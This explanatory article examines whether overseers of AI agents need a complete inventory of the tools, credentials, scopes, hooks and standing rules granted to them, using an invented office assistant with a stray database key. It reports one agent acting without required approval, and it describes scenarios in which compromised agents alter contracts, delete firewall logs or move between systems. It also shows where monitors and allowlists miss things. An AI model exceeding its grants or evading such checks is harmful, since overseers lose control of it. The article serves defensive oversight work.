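# Making an AI agent's granted capabilities legible to the people overseeing it

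## What an agent is granted and who oversees it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, often many in a row without a person's input. A language model alone produces only text, but once someone connects it to a mailbox, calendar or disk, it can also send email, move meetings or delete files. A grant is anything given to an agent that widens what it can do, whether or not anyone recorded it. Grants include tools, permissions, connected accounts and settings that stay in effect after the session in which someone added them.

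An overseer is anyone responsible for watching, limiting or stopping an agent. Making an agent's granted capabilities legible means giving its overseers a full, human-readable list of them, called an inventory. The central question is whether meaningful oversight requires a complete inventory.

Agents that are granted many capabilities are now consumer products. OpenAI opened its proactive personal assistants, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A dot has its own computer, works through the apps its owner connects, starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and keeps working between conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six security agencies from Australia, the United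 States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### How an agent acts

An AI model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Suppose a person asks an assistant to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. The software around the model sends it the person's message and a list of operations it can request. The model returns a structured request that names one operation, "update event", and gives the new date. The software carries out the operation and sends the result back to the model, which either requests another operation or writes its final reply.

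The software can check a request before carrying out the operation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts its rules into deny, ask and allow, and applies them in that order, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. The software enforces these rules, and the model can't override them. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete old events", affects what the model tries to do but not what the software allows.

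A call that passes the check runs with a credential, a secret that proves on whose authority the request is made. The calendar service accepts or rejects the change based on that credential, regardless of whether a person or a model chose the new date.

To find out what an agent can reach, an overseer has to look outside the model, at the operations available to the agent, the rules in the surrounding software and the credentials sent with the agent's calls.

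### The kinds of grant

A *tool* is an operation the agent can call, such as sending a message. Many tools come from outside the agent's own software through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools on separate servers. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares it to USB-C, which replaced separate cables for different devices. For example, a calendar company can run an MCP server from which any compatible assistant can request a list of tools, including "create event", with a description of each tool and the inputs it expects. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows this list to change over time and to vary with the authorisation that accompanies the request, so two people who connect to the same server may get different tools. The specification also says that applications "should" show which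 tools the model has and let a person refuse a call, but it uses "must" for other requirements.

A *connector* lets the agent act in an outside service through a person's or organisation's account. For example, once someone connects Google Drive, the agent can search the files there.

Every connector that signs in to an account uses a *credential*, such as the token Google issues after a person signs in and agrees to the connection. The usual procedure is OAuth, which lets a person authorize one service to act in another without sharing a password. What the agent can reach depends on whose credential it uses. Anthropic's connectors normally inherit the permissions of the person who connected them, so the agent can't open a file that person can't open. A custom connector with a shared credential can reach whatever that credential allows. The credential can also change from one request to the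 next. When Claude starts work on its own in a team channel, it uses the channel's access and never a member's connectors, but in a one-to-one message it uses that member's own connectors.

A *scope* is a named bundle of access that a service attaches to a credential. The scope `gmail.readonly` lets an agent search and read a person's mail but not send any. Scope names can mislead a reader who does not know that one scope can include another. xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar* explains that `gmail.modify` includes everything in `gmail.readonly`, and that the company's Grok assistant requests only `gmail.modify` when an organisation turns on the tools for changing mail. Someone checking that account would find no scope with "read" in its name, although the agent can read every message.

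People use the word *permission* loosely for all of these. More narrowly, a permission is a setting that determines whether an agent can take an action freely, only after a person approves, or not at all. For example, an administrator might set "send email" to "Needs approval". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes app permissions, which determine when ChatGPT asks before using an action, from two other controls. Authorisation at the outside provider determines which account and access ChatGPT has, and action controls determine which of an app's actions are available. Someone who looks only at app permissions learns when ChatGPT will ask for approval, but little about what it can access or do.

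A *standing rule* is a saved decision to allow, ask about or block a kind of action in future. If someone chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" at Claude Code's permission prompt for a project's test command, Claude Code saves a rule allowing that command to a settings file. The rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository, so the prompt for that command does not appear again. Approval of a file edit lasts only until the session ends, although the two approvals can feel identical to the person clicking.

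A *persistent hook* is a command or instruction that runs automatically at a set event or time and stays in place after the session in which someone added it. For example, a hook might load the latest sales figures whenever a session opens. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can attach hooks to many points in a session, including its start, its end and every tool call. These hooks are stored in settings files and plugins, and they also run inside any subagent (a helper agent that the main one starts). Tasks that ChatGPT can run on a schedule or in response to an outside event are persistent hooks too. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* notes that such a task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval.

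### Skill and access

In writing about AI, "capability" can mean a model's skill, such as how well it writes code, plans a long task or finds a weakness in a program. It can also mean the access the model has been given, which is the subject here. The two call for different work. A model that writes excellent emails can't send any until someone gives it a tool for sending them, while a much weaker model with that tool can send a bad email to every customer.

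An agent's skill and its privileges call for different remedies. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends testing agents for unexpected or emergent abilities and, separately, cutting their privileges to the minimum a task needs. Its examples of excessive privileges are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. This access would be excessive however well the model did its job.

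What an agent can do with a given grant still depends on its skill. The same guidance warns that agents may chain tools together in sequences nobody anticipated, and a more capable model will presumably find more of them. Replacing the model can therefore change what an agent can do without changing its inventory of access, so overseers need to test the model to detect that kind of change.

### The office assistant and its ten grants

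The running example is an invented office assistant that works for one employee of a company. Its setup lists ten grants.

| No. | Listed grant | Kind | What it lets the assistant do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read mail | Connector | Search and open messages in the employee's mailbox |
| 2 | Send mail | Connector | Send messages from the employee's address |
| 3 | Read and write a calendar | Connector | See, create, move and delete events |
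| 4 | Read a shared drive | Connector | Open files that the company keeps in common |
| 5 | Fetch web pages | Tool | Load a page from the internet and read it |
| 6 | Run shell commands, with network access, in one project folder | Tool | Run programs by typed command, work with the folder's files and exchange data with other computers |
| 7 | Startup hook | Persistent hook | Run a set command whenever a session opens |
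| 8 | Nightly job | Persistent hook | Carry out a saved instruction every night |
| 9 | Memory file | Stored notes | Carry information from one session into later ones |
| 10 | Saved rule for calendar changes | Standing rule | Change the calendar without asking |

The items in the table are common. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* gives a similar list of what a company's agent can use, including attached files, memory, connected apps, custom MCP servers, and schedules or triggers.

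The project folder also holds a key to a customer database, which a developer might have left there for a script. The assistant can run commands in that folder, so it can read and use the key. Although nobody listed it, the key is a grant because it widens what the assistant can do, and it may well matter more than anything in the table. Stray secrets like this are a known hazard, and the Australian Signals Directorate guidance names API keys, the credentials that programs use with one another, among the sensitive material that agent systems often hold. Even without the key, the table's ten separate rows would not show the assistant's effective authority, which is everything it can bring about by using its grants singly, together or through other programs.

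### Four overseers and their questions

The employee who uses the assistant wants to know what it can do in their name and how to stop it. Commercial products answer this only in part. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and then tested the settings of five commercial agents by granting access, assigning tasks and revoking the access. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, and it created one without asking. They reproduced the result on at least three occasions in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a reopened session still had its earlier folder access, and they found no way to withdraw that access within the app. They tested a few fast-changing products from the outside, so their findings may not describe the current versions. The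 findings do establish that an agent's behaviour can differ from its settings, and that a user who sees only the settings screen cannot tell when it does.

An administrator looks after many agents at once and needs to know which agents and connectors the organisation has, whose accounts they use, and what people can switch on without the administrator. Administrators have fairly strong controls. On its business plans, Anthropic lets an organisation's owners set each connector action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users cannot override the setting. Owners can also authorise a connector once for everyone, after which members inherit access at their first login. This is convenient, but it gives people grants they never personally chose. OpenAI has administrators choose whether actions newly added to an app switch on automatically, switch on only if they read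 data, or stay off. Choosing to keep new actions off does not disable actions that were already on.

A security reviewer needs to know the worst that someone could make the agent do, and knowing the intended use of a grant helps only a little with that. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. A security reviewer looking at the office assistant would check row 6 first and ask what else is in the project folder.

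An auditor arrives later, often from outside, and needs to know who approved each grant, when they approved it, and whether the agent stayed within it. A list of current grants doesn't show this, so the auditor also needs dates, names and earlier versions of the list. The agencies recommend recording chains of grants so that a reader can trace how access passed from a person to an agent and perhaps on to another agent.

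In a small firm one person may hold all four roles, and a private user of a personal agent usually does. Each role still has different questions, so a screen designed to answer those of the first role will not answer those of the last.

### Inventory, monitoring and log

Overseers work with three kinds of record, and products and policies often don't distinguish between them. An inventory lists what the agent may do, monitoring shows what it is doing now, and a log records what it did. For the office assistant's calendar, the inventory states that the assistant may change events without asking. Monitoring shows that it is now moving the Thursday meeting, and the log has an entry for each of the eleven events it moved last month.

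The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends keeping a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorised roles, and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. It also recommends real-time monitoring of agents' behaviour and comprehensive logs that people and software review together. The registry is the closest of these to an inventory of grants, but a list of agents and their roles is less detailed than a list of every grant each agent holds.

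Logs, monitoring and an inventory of grants can't replace one another. A log records only what happened, so a dangerous permission that the agent has never used leaves no entry. Log entries can also look legitimate when the conduct was not, as in the procurement scenario, where the attacker acted under the agent's trusted identity. The agencies caution that agents can outpace the people monitoring them, and that tools may operate outside the monitored system. Some tools run on the model provider's servers, where, as Anthropic explains, one request can set off several searches before the customer's application receives any response. An inventory doesn't show whether the agent used a grant, or how well.

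The database key would not show up in the inventory, the monitoring or the log. Nobody listed it in the inventory, and the other two can't pick it up until a command uses it.

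## Whether oversight must start from a complete inventory

The obvious remedy for the unlisted database key is to list everything the office assistant holds before anyone relies on it. The argument for making such a list a precondition of oversight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseeing an agent means being able to anticipate its harmful actions, notice them, stop them and reconstruct them afterwards.
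2. Each of these abilities requires knowledge of what the agent can do.
3. Only a complete inventory that a person can read supplies that knowledge.
4. Therefore nobody can oversee an agent without a complete, readable inventory.

The conclusion is that an inventory is necessary, meaning that oversight fails without one. Saying that an inventory is enough for oversight to succeed would be a different claim, and saying that it is useful would be a much weaker claim than either. A floor plan is useful to firefighters, for example, but they can put out fires without one.

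The definition of oversight in the first premise is a reasonable minimum. The EU's AI Act has a similar list for high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which requires that overseers be able to understand a system's "relevant capacities and limitations", monitor it, override its output and stop it. The Act covers reconstruction separately, through a duty to keep logs. A person could nominally have all of these abilities and still fail as an overseer for lack of authority, which is presumably why the European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". An inventory is therefore not sufficient, because an employee who can read a perfect list of the assistant's grants but can't revoke any of them provides little oversight.

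### What each ability requires an overseer to know

Anticipating harm depends most on knowing the agent's grants. To judge whether the office assistant could send customer records to a stranger, a security reviewer needs to know whether it can both reach the records and send data out. The ten-row list shows several ways to send data out and no way to reach the customer database, so the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the risk is small. Even here, the reviewer doesn't strictly need a list, because proof that nothing in the project folder can connect to the database would settle the question just as well.

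People can notice harm with much less than a complete inventory. If a customer complains about a strange email, the company learns that something is wrong even if it never knew what its assistant could do. But knowing what an agent has been granted helps an overseer decide where to watch and judge whether the agent can tamper with the evidence. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to its file system so that the agent can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. Anyone who relied on those logs needed to know beforehand that the agent could delete them.

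A person can close an agent's program without any list of what it can do, but some grants outlast the session. If the employee closes the office assistant, the nightly job still runs that night. Disabling the employee's account should cut off mail, calendar and drive together, even if nobody knows which scopes the connectors held, but it doesn't affect the database key, which doesn't belong to that account. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds that stopping an agent may also mean stopping the sub-agents it has started, and that methods for determining when an agent has created one were lacking. To stop an agent for good, an overseer therefore needs a much shorter list than a full inventory: what can restart the agent, what it has started, and which of its credentials work independently of the account.

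Reconstruction relies mainly on logs. An investigator who finds an odd connection in the database's log can trace it to the key used and add the missing row to the inventory at that point. A dated inventory would make this quicker and would also show whether anyone had approved the access, which a log of actions usually doesn't.

The second premise is therefore too strong. People can notice harm and reconstruct how it happened by starting from the harm itself, and they can stop an agent with only a partial list of its capabilities. Only anticipating harm requires knowing the full limits of what the agent can do, but anticipation is also the only one of these abilities that helps before any damage has occurred.

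### Visibility without a list of grants

An influential account by Chan and colleagues of what outsiders need to know about agents doesn't start from an inventory. They define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used, and they assess three kinds of measure for increasing it.

An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a header on a request to a bank. The other two measures are real-time monitoring and activity logs. Chan and colleagues describe versions of each that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusive they are, and call for more research before anyone mandates them.

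A list of grants appears in the paper as an optional attachment to an identifier, called an agent card, and not as one of the three measures. A card could name the tools and services the agent can access, its permissions (such as whether it has administrator rights in a terminal), and whether it has a set lifetime. It could also record the agent's goal, its developers and the results of tests on the underlying model. According to the paper, a fuller card is more useful but takes more resources to collect and analyse and intrudes further on privacy, so the amount of detail should probably rise with the risk of the activity.

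This is weak evidence against the prerequisite argument, because the paper is mostly about what regulators, service providers and the public can learn about agents that other people run. It concentrates on deployers, the companies that operate agents for users, because these companies can already see an agent's inputs and outputs. The employee with the office assistant is in a different position. The paper also gives a reason to keep a list for each agent. Two agents built on the same underlying system can have different tools, so testing the system before release doesn't reveal what either agent can reach.

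In a blog post that summarises the paper *Visibility into AI Agents* and shares its title, Chan adds that information alone doesn't reduce risk, because somebody needs a process for acting on it. Chan also suggests limiting how much detail overseers collect, since it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool without knowing what passed through it. An inventory has an advantage over a log here, because it can show that the assistant is able to read the employee's mail without revealing what the mail says.

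### Confinement

Suppose the company runs the office assistant inside a sealed virtual machine with a single exit. A gate at the exit checks each outgoing request against a short list of permitted operations and refuses everything else (default deny). The customer database isn't on the list, so the assistant can't use the key in the project folder to reach it. Any other stray secret, forgotten script or leftover hook inside the machine can't harm anything outside it either, so the overseer only has to understand the gate.

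This objection seriously weakens the argument, because an overseer doesn't need to know every capability an agent has been granted if a reliable boundary makes the unknown ones harmless.

But the gate works from an allowlist, which is itself an inventory of what may pass. A default-deny allowlist has one advantage over a descriptive inventory, which is that people tend to discover its omissions. If somebody leaves out access the agent needs, a task fails and sooner or later a person complains, whereas an omission from a descriptive inventory leaves the agent with access that no overseer knows about.

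The prerequisite argument calls for a list that a person can read, and many working allowlists would fail that test. This answers a critic who might say the argument is true by definition because almost any control contains a list of some kind. A firewall, for example, can enforce thousands of rules that nobody has looked through for years, without giving anyone a way to judge whether the decisions behind them were good. The office assistant's gate would have to permit sending mail, because that is part of the job. Someone would still have to decide whether the assistant may write to people outside the company, and would need to read the list to notice that this needs deciding.

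Confinement also works only if the gate covers every route and checks every request. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes an organisation that adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer support agent, grants it broad access at start-up and never thoroughly reviews its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

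The same guidance warns that incomplete or outdated allowlists can give agents access beyond what anyone intended. Under strict default deny, a missing entry blocks access, so the warning better fits entries that are no longer needed and lists that restrict some routes but leave others open. The latter happened in 2026, when a misconfiguration gave agents in supposedly simulated security tests a live internet connection.

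An allowlist also reveals very little about some agents. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) describes computer-use agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. Such an agent can do anything a person could do on that computer, without a separate tool for each action. Its list of tools might have one entry, "use the computer". That list would be accurate and complete, but the overseer would still have to find out which accounts the computer is signed in to.

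### Monitoring behaviour

Overseers can also do without an inventory by watching what the agent does. A bank looks for suspicious payments and freezes the account when it finds them, without listing everything a cardholder could buy. Chan and colleagues suggest that when an agent begins to exert unusual influence, such as by making very large transactions, the deployer could similarly pause the activity until it has verified that the user approved.

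Monitoring has one clear advantage over a list: nobody has to have foreseen the grant. If the office assistant used the database key, a monitor on the company network could flag the connection even though no one had recorded the key. Monitoring can also catch harm that would not appear in any single agent's inventory. For example, many agents moving data quickly between services at the same time could overload a system, even though one agent doing so might cause no problem.

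Yet a monitor needs something to compare behaviour with. Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring may work best for breaches of clear rules, such as limits on an agent's tools and permissions. Whoever writes such a rule has to know which tools and permissions the agent is supposed to have. A monitor can instead look for departures from normal behaviour, which the Australian Signals Directorate guidance also recommends, but normal behaviour can include misuse of an excessive grant, as when an assistant has read the customer database every night since its first week.

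Timing matters more, because the network monitor would flag a connection only after the assistant had opened it, and copying a customer table might take seconds. By contrast, if the assistant wrongly moves a meeting, the employee can move it back. Monitoring can replace an inventory where actions are easy to observe and undo, which probably covers a good deal of office work, but it is a poor substitute where the first use of a grant does the damage.

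For such cases the agencies recommend that a person review and approve actions in advance where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. They also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Designers can set these approval requirements only if they already know which of the agent's grants allow such actions.

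### Records that only software reads

A company with thousands of agents could keep complete records of their grants and have only software read them. Programs would compare each record with company policy, revoke any grant that broke it and refuse requests from unregistered agents. There is a good case for leaving people out of this, since nobody can reread thousands of lists every morning, and research on Android phones found that most people pay little attention to permission lists even when the list is short and the phone is their own.

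Much of the Australian Signals Directorate guidance already relies on automation of this kind. It recommends a central decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. It also refers organisations buying agent systems to the software bill of materials, a structured list of a product's software components that programs can search for parts with known flaws.

The objection is a good reason not to require anyone to read every inventory routinely, but the records still need to be readable. Software can confirm that the office assistant's grants match the policy, but a person wrote the policy, and a person has to notice mistakes in it, such as letting every assistant run shell commands with network access. After an incident, an employee who asks whether the assistant could have opened the salary file needs a prompt answer in ordinary language. A structured record is good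 enough if someone can get that answer from it on demand. The guidance calls for human-readable logs of tool use but not for human-readable records of privileges, which seems to be an accidental omission.

### Complete for high-impact actions

These objections leave room for a narrower claim, that oversight must start from an inventory that is complete for high-impact actions. An inventory meets this standard if every route by which the agent could cause serious or irreversible harm is either listed or blocked by a boundary that someone has tested. For the office assistant, the inventory could describe the shared drive in one line if nothing on it is sensitive. It would have to name the database key, the ability to send mail outside the company, the shell's network access, and the hook and job that run without anyone present.

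The sources also recommend matching oversight to risk. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and applying safeguards to match. A company that classified the office assistant's actions this way would already have most of the shorter list.

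Companies oversee their staff without listing everything each employee could do. They supervise people, review their work and rely on the threat of dismissal. Most also keep track of who has keys to the building, who can sign contracts and who can approve payments, but they don't record trivial permissions. Agents need roughly the same kind of inventory, and the case for it is stronger because they can take many consequential actions before a person notices.

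High-impact grants can be in unremarkable places. The database key, for example, was in an ordinary project folder. Even a short list of such grants may therefore take a wide search. The company could narrow the search by starting with the few systems where harm would be serious. It could ask whoever runs the customer database which keys are valid, where copies of them are stored and which programs can read those copies. The answers would lead to the project folder and from there to the assistant. This method fails for systems the company has forgotten it owns, and it can miss grants that look minor alone but become serious in combination.

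The claim of necessity holds up fairly well in this limited form. An overseer with neither the list nor the tested boundary will learn of a dangerous grant when the agent, or someone who has taken control of it, uses the grant.

### What official texts ask for

Governments have begun to publish guidance on agents, and it is clearer about listing agents than about listing the capabilities each agent has been granted. The most detailed is non-binding joint guidance from six security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. CISA, an American cybersecurity agency that co-wrote it, announced it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

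The guidance does ask for an inventory of agents. It says organisations should compare this registry with the agents actually running and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from it. Access then depends on whether an identity is listed. This would not necessarily stop the office assistant from using the database key, because the database would accept it as a valid key that some script was entitled to use.

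For grants, the Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends that organisations restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions and forbid them to modify their own privileges. It also recommends keeping a registry of third-party components, logging privilege changes, and auditing regularly for drift, meaning changes in an agent's grants since the last review. Someone who combined these separate records could reconstruct much of an agent's inventory, but the guidance doesn't recommend combining them. The office assistant's nightly job and its saved rule for calendar changes also have no obvious place in any of the records.

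Singapore's framework, published in January 2026 by IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator, comes closer to calling for a readable account of an agent's grants. It separates an agent's autonomy, how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act, from its "action-space", the range of actions it may take. The action-space depends mainly on the agent's tools, which systems they reach, and whether they can change data or only read it. As a baseline, IMDA says organisations should inform users of an agent's range of actions, its access to data and the users' own responsibilities. A one-paragraph summary might meet this baseline, so a complete list isn't required. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. According to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, IMDA suggests human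 approval at significant checkpoints and least-privilege access to tools and data.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still drafting its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. The preliminary version, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, came out in December 2025 and drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST was extending the technical content in May 2026, and agents were on the agenda of a working session that month, according to the slides in its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). *NIST's New Cyber AI Profile Signals a Shift*, from the security vendor C1, interprets the draft to mean that organisations need inventories of AI models, agents and integrations, a reading in which a vendor has an interest. If that reading is right, a list of integrations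 would go further than a list of agents, but it could still leave out the scopes behind each connection.

The AI Act is the only one of these texts with the force of law, and its three articles most relevant to oversight don't require an inventory of granted capabilities. These articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They wouldn't cover an ordinary office assistant unless the company used it for a high-risk purpose.

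The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to supply instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. This information covers the system's purpose, accuracy, robustness, known risks, oversight measures and logs. It isn't an inventory of what an agent has been granted, because the article uses "capabilities" to mean how well the system performs and doesn't mention tools, permissions or connected accounts. The provider also writes the instructions before any customer connects anything, so it could list the connectors a product supports but couldn't know which mailbox and drive an employee would later link.

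Article 14 leaves more room for interpretation. An overseer who doesn't know that an agent can send mail hardly understands its "capacities", so a court or regulator might decide that the duty includes knowing the agent's major grants. The text doesn't state this, but technical standards might, and the Act presumes that systems conforming to its official standards meet the corresponding requirements. Only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

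Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. This creates a public inventory of systems, but the inventory could be complete without showing what any of them can access. A company could comply with all three articles without learning that its agent had a key to the customer database.

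None of the three articles applies yet. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the European Parliament's timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products under Annex I.

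## Finding everything an agent has been granted

Somebody has to search for the database key and anything else missing from the office assistant's ten-row list. It makes sense to start with the agent's own software, which the vendor documents, then move to outside accounts and stray credentials, which nobody documents in one place. Saved settings that take effect later come next, and sub-agents come last because they inherit from everything before them.

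Claude Code is a good worked example because most of its settings are stored in plain files that anyone at the computer can open. Other agents use different names, locations and rules, so an overseer has to look up the equivalents for each product.

### Agents that nobody recorded

A search covers only agents somebody knows about. An employee can connect an agent to a work mailbox in a few minutes without telling anyone, and a developer can leave one running on a server. An organisation can look for traces of these agents in the list of apps connected to its work accounts, the software installed on its computers, network traffic to AI companies, and expense claims for subscriptions. If someone forwards work email to an agent on their own laptop, that agent may not appear in any of these.

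Surveys don't seem to have measured how many organisations lack an inventory of grants. The closest figures are in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), which reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval in the past year.

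The 51% figure does not measure how many organisations lack an inventory, since a company can list every grant without logging every action, or the reverse. Who paid for the survey also matters, because the results suit companies that sell access controls. Zorz quotes a vice-president at one such company, Illumio, who thinks organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

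### Layers of settings

One agent's grants rarely come from a single file. Claude Code assembles them from five layers, which Anthropic ranks as follows.

| Layer, highest first | Location | Who can write to it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | Anthropic's servers, a device-management policy or a system file | Administrators | Wherever the organisation deploys it |
| Command line | Options typed when starting the agent | Whoever starts the session | That session |
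| Project local | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project | The user, and Claude Code when the user saves an approval | That user's sessions in that project |
| Shared project | `.claude/settings.json` in the project | Anyone who can change the project's shared code | Everyone with a copy of the project |
| User | `~/.claude/settings.json` in the user's home folder | The user | All of that user's projects on that computer |

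When two layers set the same on-off option, the higher layer's value normally applies. A user's personal settings rank lowest, which may surprise the user. For example, if an employee turns off all hooks in their user settings but the project's shared file sets the same option to keep hooks on, hooks still run in that project.

Claude Code handles lists differently, combining the allowed actions from every layer so that no file can remove an entry that another file added. It combines hooks the same way. For most standing rules and hooks, then, a reviewer has to read every layer. An administrator can change this with a managed setting that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from the lower layers. As a safeguard, "allow" rules in a project's shared file take effect only after the user marks the folder as trusted, while "deny" rules apply at once.

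Claude Code's `/status` command lists the loaded settings files but doesn't show which file supplied each value. To trace a particular grant, the reviewer has to open the files.

The managed layer can have several sources. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of the content in the others. It gives no warning, although `/status` names the sources it skipped. An administrator who adds a rule to a file on every computer might not realise that a policy from Anthropic's web console has displaced the whole file.

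The layers also depend on where the agent runs. According to Anthropic, a policy stored on an employee's computer doesn't apply to a session on Anthropic's servers, and a Cowork session never fetches the policy set in the web console. A user's personal settings don't carry over to a cloud session either. The same employee's agents could therefore have different capabilities on a laptop and in the cloud, so the search has to cover both.

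### 1. Built-in tools

An agent's software comes with built-in tools. Claude Code, for example, has tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands, fetching web pages and starting sub-agents. The vendor can add more in an update. Overseers can easily miss these tools because nobody at their company chose them.

One tool can also make up for the lack of another. Anthropic gives the example of a sub-agent whose only tools are for reading files, searching them and running shell commands. It has no editing tool, but it can still change files through the shell. An inventory that lists "shell" without explaining this would mislead most readers.

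A reviewer can separate built-in tools from later additions by starting the agent with its customisations turned off. Anthropic's Claude Code has a "safe mode" that turns off plugins, hooks, MCP servers, custom agents and memory, while built-in tools and permissions work normally. Some managed settings stay on, so safe mode doesn't remove every customisation. The list of things it turns off is a useful checklist for the rest of the search, because it includes items that few people would think of, such as the commands that produce the status line text.

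For the office assistant, this step confirms rows 5 and 6, web pages and the shell.

### 2. MCP servers and plugins

Claude Code can load an MCP server from a user's configuration, a project's shared `.mcp.json` file, the organisation's settings or a plugin, which is an installable package of additions. By default, a server that a user adds is available only in the project where they added it. A reviewer who lists servers with `claude mcp list` in one folder may therefore miss servers that the user added in other projects.

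Plugins are the easiest source to overlook. According to Anthropic, a server from a project's shared file waits for the user's approval, but a plugin's servers start automatically when someone enables the plugin. A person who installs a plugin for one feature may not realise that it also added a connection to a database. The `/mcp` panel marks servers that came from plugins. For some of them, the command that shows a server's details hides how the server starts, because that information can contain credentials. The reviewer then has to look in the plugin's files.

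A server's list of tools can change, and Claude Code fetches the new list automatically, so an inventory made on Monday could be missing a tool on Tuesday even though nobody at the company changed anything. Each server's entry should therefore give the date someone read its list of tools.

The office assistant has no plugins and no MCP servers apart from its connectors.

### 3. Connected accounts

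The agent's product and the outside service each keep a record of a connected account, and the two records can differ. According to Anthropic, when someone removes a remote MCP server, Claude Code deletes its own copy of the server's OAuth tokens but doesn't revoke them at the service that issued them. The connection disappears from the agent's list, but the tokens can remain valid until they expire, and anyone with another copy could use them. The user can run a logout command before removing the server, which revokes the tokens if the service supports revocation. A reviewer should check the outside service's page of connected apps as well as the agent's list.

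Administrators who rely only on Claude Code's managed MCP file would also miss some connectors. An organisation can use this file to control Claude Code's MCP servers, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't apply to the connectors that the desktop app passes to its local sessions.

The office assistant's mail, calendar and drive connectors all use the employee's account. The assistant can read each new file that a colleague adds to the shared drive, so its access can grow without any change to the drive connector's settings.

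### 4. Credentials within reach

An agent that can run commands can use any credential those commands can read, including credentials people had already left in files such as scripts, configuration files and old notes. Programs called secret scanners can find text that looks like a key but often miss passwords made of ordinary words.

Credentials are also commonly stored in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts. According to Anthropic, hooks in Claude Code inherit nearly all of them. If a developer sets a database password in a terminal window and then starts the agent there, every hook can read it. Claude Code has an option that removes some variables from the programs it starts, but it is off by default.

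An agent on a company server may also inherit a service account, an account meant for programs rather than people. It then has whatever access the account was given for other programs. Searching the disk for credentials may not reveal this, because some cloud platforms issue a temporary credential to any program on the machine that requests one. The reviewer has to look up the service account's permissions in the cloud platform.

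Anyone who can save a file in the agent's folder or configure its machine can add a credential, often without knowing that an agent runs there. No settings screen lists these credentials. The best way to find them is to search on the same machine, in the same folder and under the same account the agent uses. A search from an administrator's account would turn up many files that the agent can't open, and a search from another employee's account might miss some that it can.

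This step finds the key to the customer database. The inventory should record the key's location, owner and purpose but not the key itself, since a document containing working keys would be dangerous. The key's text doesn't show whether it allows changing records or only reading them, so the reviewer also has to ask whoever runs the database.

### 5. Standing rules

According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves standing rules in a local settings file and configures Git, the system many developers use to share code, to ignore that file. This keeps personal choices out of the team's code, but someone reviewing the shared code won't see the rules. An employee with twelve projects could have twelve of these files.

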